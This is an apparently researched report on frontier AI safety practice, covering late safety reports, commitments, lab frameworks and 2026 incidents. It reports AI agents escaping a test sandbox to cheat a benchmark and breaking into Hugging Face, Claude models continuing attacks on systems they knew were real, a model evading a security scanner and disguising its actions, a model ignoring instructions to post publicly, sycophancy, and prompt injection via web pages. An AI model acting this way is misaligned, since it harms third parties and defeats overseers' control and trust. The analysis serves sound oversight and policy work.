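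The confidence turned out to be justified, though only narrowly for cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it reached an alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google took this as a sign that models might reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, and promised more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. The March model also solved two of five challenges that tested whether it could act stealthily. Its answers about biological and nuclear weapons were more detailed than its predecessor's but did not consistently get a user past the hardest steps. By Google's own measurements, late publication probably did little direct harm. But people outside the company could not have known this in March, and security teams would want to hear promptly about a result like the cyber alert.

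On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from British politicians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories from both houses of Parliament and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, though press reports said there were 60. The signatories accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and argued that calling a publicly accessible model experimental did not release it from its safety obligations. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to commit to a timeline for safety reports, and to say which governments and independent groups had tested each model and when.

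In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a Google spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks by outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute. Google told TIME that the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro included the Institute and the companies Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that the Institute received the model only after its release on 25 March. The first statement was therefore true, but a reader would easily have taken it to mean that the government's experts had checked the model before the public got it.

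The politicians had a stronger case about disclosure than about testing. At Seoul, companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves room for a company to test internally first. Even PauseAI's background document, which makes the campaign's case, says only that Google violated the "spirit" of that promise. Google had also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in its risk assessments. It did not answer journalists' questions about this in April, and its updated card mentioned outside testers without naming them. Explaining their involvement would have taken a sentence or two and would not have delayed the launch, so the experimental label does not seem to justify the omission.

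The British government did not say whether Google had complied. When a member of Parliament asked for its assessment in July, the minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the Institute was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

### Other reasons for a late or missing report

A company can publish a system card late even for a product it doesn't label experimental. OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 and published the system card 23 days later. Despite its name, deep research was a paid tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI offered it first to Pro subscribers, according to the company's *Introducing deep research* (2025). Willison (2025) noted in *Deep research System Card* that OpenAI began extending it to Plus subscribers on the day the card came out. Pro cost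 $200 a month and Plus cost $20.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that the company completed rigorous safety tests and internal reviews before the first launch, then ran more human and automated tests before the wider release. This was much closer to a real staged release than Google's, because the high price kept the first group fairly small. Still, the early customers lacked information that anyone giving the tool confidential files would want from the first day. For example, the card describes how malicious instructions hidden in a web page could hijack the tool. One such attack, which used images, worked in 18.5% of trials before OpenAI added protections and in 2.6% afterwards. The card also warns that more sophisticated attacks were likely in the real world.

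Two days after publishing this card, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview" with a system card dated the same day. OpenAI (2025) called the model its largest and most knowledgeable yet, and reported that extensive safety evaluations before deployment found no significant increase in risk over existing models. So a company can call a launch experimental and still publish its safety report on time. Google says it also ran its tests before release, and it could have published at least a summary of them.

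OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no system card for it. The company said the model was "not a frontier model" because its own reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. This defence has some force, because the White House commitments cover only some models. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, and the September 2023 version applied to models more powerful than the signing company's most advanced one. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives both wordings. GPT-4.1 probably falls outside both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly covered, as Nolan and Kahn pointed out.

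However, a model can be behind the frontier and still be more dangerous than the last model its developer reported on. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had shown some risks in safety tests, though below the level at which the company would have held it back. Kahn and Nolan noted that, without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. If a rule applies only to the most capable model, a company can release stronger and stronger models behind the advancing frontier without reporting on any of them.

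Meta released Llama 4 in the same month with a card about as short as Google's first one, and AI safety experts criticised that too. These launches suggest that the pressure to release quickly mattered more than the "experimental" label. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. Shorter testing also leaves less time to write up the results, and a company whose report is not ready on launch day has a reason to look for an explanation.

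### Scoring companies against their promises

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to measure whether companies keep such promises. They examined all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by 2024. The commitments are loosely worded, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside testers or reports its model's limitations. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, using information available by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

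The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best on commitments that required little of them or suited their business. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such content got the points automatically. The lowest average, 17%, was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual company scores it reports fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their adversarial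 testing covered all the risks named in the commitments, or that they had a proper arrangement for sharing information with the government.

These figures measure what companies disclose, which can differ a good deal from what they do. A company with excellent security might score zero for weight protection because it keeps the details secret, with some reason. But the researchers scored vague promises generously. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. An earlier review by MIT Technology Review, which Wang and colleagues discuss, relied on what companies told journalists. Six of the seven original signatories responded. The review also found more progress on testing and watermarking than on public reporting and information sharing, so the broad pattern does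 not seem to depend on one method.

The study's main limitation for judging launches is that none of its 30 indicators covers when a company publishes. A developer could release every safety report three weeks late and keep a perfect score. The study also looked mainly at one flagship model per company, so a missing card for a lesser model like GPT-4.1 might not count against the company. Google's 77% covers conduct up to December 2024, less than three months before it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A useful follow-up would record, for every major release, how many days passed between public access and the first report with results for dangerous capabilities.

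### Does the label protect anyone?

Developers have good reasons to label a new system experimental. The label lets them warn people that the system may make mistakes and that they should not rely on it for anything important. It also lets developers invite reports of problems, and some previews have led to better products. OpenAI first offered Operator, a tool that carries out tasks in a web browser, as a research preview. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company built on the safety controls from that preview when it combined Operator with deep research in July 2025.

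Large numbers of users can also find faults that testers miss. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in every 100,000 conversations. A thousand testers who hold ten conversations each would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million users who did the same would see it about 100 times. But those 100 harmful answers would go to members of the public, some of whom may act on them, so the defence of a preview depends heavily on how many users it has. ChatGPT had a million users after about a week, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was open to hundreds of millions of people within days. A developer who wants feedback at small scale can cap the number of accounts, start with a small group as OpenAI did with deep research, or invite testers.

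A warning also reaches only the user. It may stop a student from trusting a wrong date, but it doesn't protect the victim of a fraud or cyberattack that someone planned with the model's help. The commitments of 2023 and 2024 are mostly about such harms to others. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter to Google, told TIME to imagine a carmaker that released a vehicle and asked the public for feedback when the brakes failed. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, which did test its model first, but it correctly shows that some of the people in danger never agreed to take part.

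Google's best argument was that an experimental model is still changing, so a full report would soon be out of date. This argument has some merit. Between April and May 2025, Google revised its automated safety tests, and the measured improvement in how well the March model followed instructions fell from 12.6 percentage points to 4.3. But Google could solve this by publishing a dated card and updating it when the results changed, as it eventually did.

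Claude Mythos Preview, the most prominent "preview" of 2026, reversed the earlier practice. "Preview" described a real limit on access, Anthropic published the system card with the announcement, and outsiders got more information than they had about many finished products. Other companies have no obligation to use the word this way.

Faster releases have also made late reports less useful. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was Google's fourth Flash model in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). With a three-week gap, a safety report published 22 days after launch, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's was, would arrive when the next model was already out. Flash models are also smaller than Google's flagship, so a company could argue, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, that promises about frontier models do not cover them.

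## What must be reassessed when a model moves into use?

A safety assessment covers a model under particular conditions, including the tools it can use, the people who can reach it and the safeguards around it. Those conditions change as the model moves from testing to internal deployment and then to release, so parts of the assessment can go out of date even if the weights stay the same. In testing, a developer needs to know what the model can do and whether the test environment will contain it. Once staff use the model for real work, the developer must also assess what the model, or an employee misusing it, could do with access to the company's code, computers and unreleased research. Release opens the model to a very large number of outside users, some of them hostile, and brings enough use that rare failures happen regularly.

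In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised safety policies for concentrating on tests before public release. It objected to treating models like ordinary products, and Kwon and Casper later made a similar objection. Before release, thieves may steal the weights, employees may secretly misuse the model, and an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own) may pursue goals that nobody intended. A developer can stop the misuse or the agent by switching the model off, but the weights can be stolen for as long as they exist. METR accepted that tests before release are probably necessary. It wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before wide internal use at the latest.

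METR's argument was mostly a prediction when it was published in January 2025. Events in the summer of 2026 supported its main claim, although the tests themselves caused the worst harm. This complicates METR's advice to test earlier, because a developer that does so gets an earlier warning but also runs dangerous tests on a model it understands less well.

### Testing: OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

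In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's computers. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers on other people's systems. They gained nothing by it. Many already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted, but they had read online about a stricter version of the program and kept going.

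OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the on-call responders had advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

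By 13 July, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July, after they had also broken into parts of its research infrastructure. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. If containment fails during testing, a model can therefore gain the kind of privileged access that a developer would normally consider only when approving internal use.

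A research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and that only a few employees used, carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Under a test based on purpose, access or money, it would have counted as research. Only a test based on what it could affect would have put it in a more dangerous category. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that Europe's reporting rules may not cover this model.

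GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, played a smaller part. The agents running on it had none of the classifiers that protect the commercial version, so assessments of that version did not cover what the agents might do. When a developer removes a product's safeguards, the product in effect returns to the testing stage, and the developer has to check the containment again.

The missing safeguards made a large difference. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The company also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging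 Face. The monitors it had at the time might not have done as well, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve them.

Staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so better detection alone would not have been enough. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This may be the most useful of its changes, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The company also locked away the research model's weights and paused some of its training.

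The test's design also contributed. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Hard tasks help to find the limits of a model's ability, but an agent that will not give up may look for a solution outside the test. Some agents refused to join in after reading the message board and recognising that the others were attacking real systems. The developer therefore needs to know how a model behaves when a task is impossible, as well as how many tasks it can solve.

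METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page independent analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the May warnings or the 27 June decision, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes. METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results.

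### Testing: three incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything.

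The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner that provided the test environments, not because they had broken out. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Each model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so when it came across real computers, it generally took them to be part of the exercise.

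In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In each run, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had considered early on that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but convinced itself otherwise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

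Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That is reasonable for most of what the models did, since they were following instructions and Anthropic had described their situation wrongly. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the truth. The newest of the three models behaved best, but six runs in three different scenarios cannot show a trend, and Anthropic itself warned against reading much into the result.

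The failure occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A failure that rare would be easy to miss in a small sample of transcripts, and Anthropic did miss it for about three months. The company concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. Even an exercise with a fictional target is risky if the model can reach real systems. According to Axios, Meta also reported after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

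### Internal use: OpenAI pauses a long-running model

A model can pass its tests and still behave badly when given longer or more open-ended work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access, saw kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests had not captured, and paused the deployment.

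In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The contest's rules said to post them on the public code site GitHub, and the model followed those instead, spending an hour getting around the restrictions that blocked it. Earlier models had given up when blocked. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The disclosure did little harm, but it shows how little a company can undo once an internal model has published something.

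In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised what it was doing and wrote in its comments that this was to avoid the scanner. Many safety controls approve or block one action at a time, so they work badly against a model that can reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

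OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it. When the company replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity, including a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, which timed out before doing so. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

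On the whole, this is a good example of how to reassess a model in use. OpenAI limited access, monitored the model, and stopped when the evidence changed. It had learned that persistent models look for ways around restrictions, but it applied that lesson in only one of the places where such models ran, and the improvements did not carry over to testing. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The next day, it explained that it had deliberately left the new safeguards off in that evaluation to measure hacking ability.

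### What an internal-use risk report should contain

Outsiders usually cannot see problems like these unless the company describes them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out what a company should report about the models it uses internally. They intend their guide to fit the reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union, but recommend more than the legal minimum. The guide centres on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe.

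The guide calls for separate arguments about a model that misbehaves on its own and about an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. Each argument should cover the means to cause harm, the motive to try, and the opportunity to succeed unnoticed.

| Source of harm | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Skill at AI research and hacking; ability to hide its reasoning or detect tests | Behaviour when it seems to be unobserved; cheating on tasks; past misbehaviour, even if minor | What it can access and change; how well monitors catch bad behaviour; results of attempts to defeat the controls |
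| An insider | How much the model adds to what public models offer; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff | Background checks; security violations; how the company handles staff who cause concern | How many people have each kind of access, including to versions with fewer filters; logging; approval by more than one person |

The three kinds of argument do not last equally well. A claim that a model lacks the means will weaken as models improve. Controls on opportunity can fail in unexpected ways, so the company should keep testing them with attacks. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most eventually, because a very capable model with wide access may have both the means and the opportunity. A lack of motive is also the hardest to establish, since models sometimes behave well only because they detect a test.

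Under the guide, a company needs a new safety case when a model poses more risk than anything it has already released, for example because the model is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misaligned goals harder to rule out. Adding one tool or fixing a bug would not normally require one, but a report every three months should catch small changes that add up. The company should include the best arguments against its own conclusions. It should give the regulator details of its defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them to get past those defences.

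A serious and unforeseen incident should also prompt a new safety case, within 14 days if it significantly undermines the old one. If OpenAI had treated the 27 June alert as such an incident, the new case would have been due on 11 July, the day its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. If the 14 days had started with the observations in late May, the company would have had to explain in early June why it was safe to continue. That report might well have helped, because under the guide a company reports which monitors it runs and where, and an honest answer would have shown that none of the chain-of-thought monitors covered these tests. But even a prompt report is too slow to stop an attack already under way. Delaney and colleagues say that reports cannot replace technical safeguards and that their usefulness is limited by the regulator's ability to assess them.

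The guide judges a model by the risk it adds to what public systems already make possible, so companies don't have to prove that a model is perfectly safe, which nobody could do. But as public models become more dangerous, the baseline rises, and an internal model can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing.

METR has tried something similar from outside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used and monitored them, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to shut down, and it expected this to change substantially within months.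 The July agents came fairly close to being a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started the runs, but it did not know what the agents were doing, and they rebuilt their message board within days of losing it. Consistent with METR's assessment, OpenAI could still shut them down once it understood what was happening.

METR assessed each company over a period of time rather than a single model before its launch, so the review could include models that might never be released. But participation was voluntary, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

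### Release: how rare failures add up

Before release, relatively few people use a model internally, and they have a great deal of access to it. After release, each user usually has much less access, but there are so many users that even a very low failure rate matters.

Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer once in every million conversations. A test of 100,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one of these answers. But if 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week, about 1,200 of them will get a seriously harmful answer every week.

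The developer does not know the true failure rate, only that a test found no failures. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians often set the upper limit at the rate where this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*. With no failures in 100,000 conversations, the limit is about 3 in 100,000, so at 95% confidence the developer cannot rule out 36,000 harmful answers a week. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million conversations without a failure, and that would still allow 1,200 harmful answers a week.

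These figures assume that test conversations resemble real ones and that failures are independent, but neither assumption is quite true. Attackers choose requests to make a model fail, and when one finds a method that works, thousands of others can copy it. The real number of failures could be far higher than estimated. Testers can also search for failures deliberately, which finds more problems than random conversations would but makes it harder to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter them.

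A gradual release reduces the number of harmful answers at first. If the developer starts with 1% of those users, it can expect about 12 harmful answers in the first week, which is enough to notice if somebody is looking for them and can recognise them. Severity also matters, since 12 rude replies may be tolerable but 12 usable sets of instructions for a weapon would not be.

### Release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

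OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how a problem can reach users when testers aren't looking for it. The company began the update on 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

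OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured approval, which a flattering model is good at getting. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which it believed had weakened the signal that previously kept flattery in check.

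With a larger trial that used the same measurements, OpenAI would probably have made the same mistake more confidently. The problem was common and fairly mild in most conversations, so the calculation about rare failures does not apply. OpenAI needed to run a different test or give more weight to the testers who had noticed something.

The problem became clear within days of real use. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it wanted, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback could not undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice over the weekend.

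The episode also shows why an updated model should be reassessed even when it keeps its name. OpenAI was adjusting an existing model, as it had done several times in the previous year. It expected the effects to be subtle and did not announce the change in advance. The company has since promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a number. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix, because removing it fully would require larger changes in how developers train their models.

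## Do labs' safety policies bind at training or at release?

Most leading AI developers have published rules on when a model needs stronger safeguards, and the firmest of those rules apply at release. Rules that apply before release usually cover only the most dangerous models or leave much to the company's judgement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are among the most detailed. In 2026 OpenAI repeatedly stopped training and testing, and promised to extend its policy to all of training, while Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to pause and relied more on publishing what it knows about its models' risks.

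### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover developing models as well as deploying them. Each company agreed to assess its models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The British government had suggested something similar the year before in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, under which developers would fix thresholds and safeguards in advance and be prepared to pause "development or deployment" if the safeguards were not in place.

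On paper, the Seoul commitments bind at training. But they call for assessments during training only "as appropriate", a qualifier that doesn't apply to the assessment before deployment, so a company that tests only its finished models can say it has complied. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is unqualified, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them. A company that doesn't test during training may also not find out in time that it should have stopped.

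In an update for the February 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) called the commitments voluntary and said it stood by them. As protections for its training environments, it listed access controls, break-in tests by friendly hackers, and rewards for reporting security flaws. These measures mostly keep outsiders from stealing secrets and do less to stop a model from escaping, as one did at OpenAI in July 2026.

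The signatories also agreed to publish policies of their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and a procedure for changing the policy. The versions in force in 2025 differed in which stages they restricted. Meta would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level, but would only withhold release of a model at the level below. Microsoft would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not mitigate. Google required a safety case before the public launch of models with certain dangerous abilities, and in September 2025 it extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

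### High before release, Critical during development

Like Meta's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) has a stricter rule for a smaller group of models. It sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model at the lower level, High, until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the upper level, Critical, it must do this while the model is still under development, whether or not it plans a release.

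OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two ways a model can reach Critical for hacking. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. A model like that could do serious damage from inside the lab, so it makes sense that the rule applies before release.

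OpenAI staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both reports and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Top management can reject this advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked this clause to growing competition. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

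*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, welcomes the framework's attention to models that misbehave during internal deployment. It mainly objects that OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because a "sufficiently minimised" risk could mean a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster or one in a million, and two honest reviewers could disagree about the same model.

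The two levels also left a gap for models that reach High but are never meant for release. The research model that carried out most of the break-in at Hugging Face was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI rated Sol High for hacking. If the research model was at the same level, the rule for development did not apply to it, and the rule for deployment would never have applied either, because OpenAI had no plans to release it.

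### Astra and the pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI first had to apply the rule for development on 7 August 2026, when it announced that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for hacking. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests.

OpenAI started the safeguards before it was certain the model was Critical, which was the right way to apply such a rule. It confirmed the rating only on 1 September, 25 days later. If it had waited, staff would have spent those weeks training and testing a Critical model under rules for a less dangerous one.

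On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed wider pauses. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results. The largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked.

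The same announcement went beyond the framework by requiring monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. A model no longer had to be Critical, or headed for customers, for this safeguard to apply. The rule would probably have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running a model.

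By the end of September, OpenAI had stopped or delayed work on several occasions.

| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | The Hugging Face incident in July | Gradually, after a check of each type of work |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Time to strengthen research environments and monitoring | After two weeks |
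| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence needed on alignment and safeguards | 28 August |
| Astra work below the new security standard | Possible Critical hacking ability | Gradually; much was still on hold on 18 August |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A research model reached the internet on 20 September | 1 October |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November |

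Only the restriction on Astra work clearly followed from a level in the framework. In August, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident, but its September account linked the two-week pause to the incident. Most of the other stops were good decisions that the framework did not clearly require.

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and also used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that, when the browser opened a single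 file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

The framework allowed OpenAI to release Astra two days after confirming the rating, because the company judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words quoted in the title, referring to artificial general intelligence. In practice, the Critical rating required more safeguards and some delay. It would have become a ban only if OpenAI had judged its own safeguards inadequate while preparing to launch what it considered its greatest achievement.

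The restart of the largest training run is harder to assess. On 18 August, OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before resuming the run. It resumed ten days later, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say in the announcement what the additional evidence was. The public got no document on the decision to resume training comparable to the system card that readers can use to assess Astra's release.

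It was also unclear who was doing the assessments. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### A second escape and a delayed release

The new controls soon failed in a small way. On 20 September, an agent working on an information-search task in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the work about two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports.

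In August, OpenAI had described network controls under which no single breach should be enough to reach the internet. A single faulty setting later allowed limited access, and the company has since added blocks in two independent layers. Staff also responded more slowly than the company's new rules seem to allow. If the 30-minute limit on checking the most severe alerts applied, they were about two hours late. The response was still far better than in the summer, when staff let a suspicious run continue and OpenAI took more than three weeks to connect its agents to the break-in.

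On 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Because of its timing, the delay probably had a real commercial cost, which makes it some of the better evidence that safety concerns can change a release date at OpenAI, even though the company's published framework does not define the bar Jain mentioned.

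### Separate safeguards for each stage

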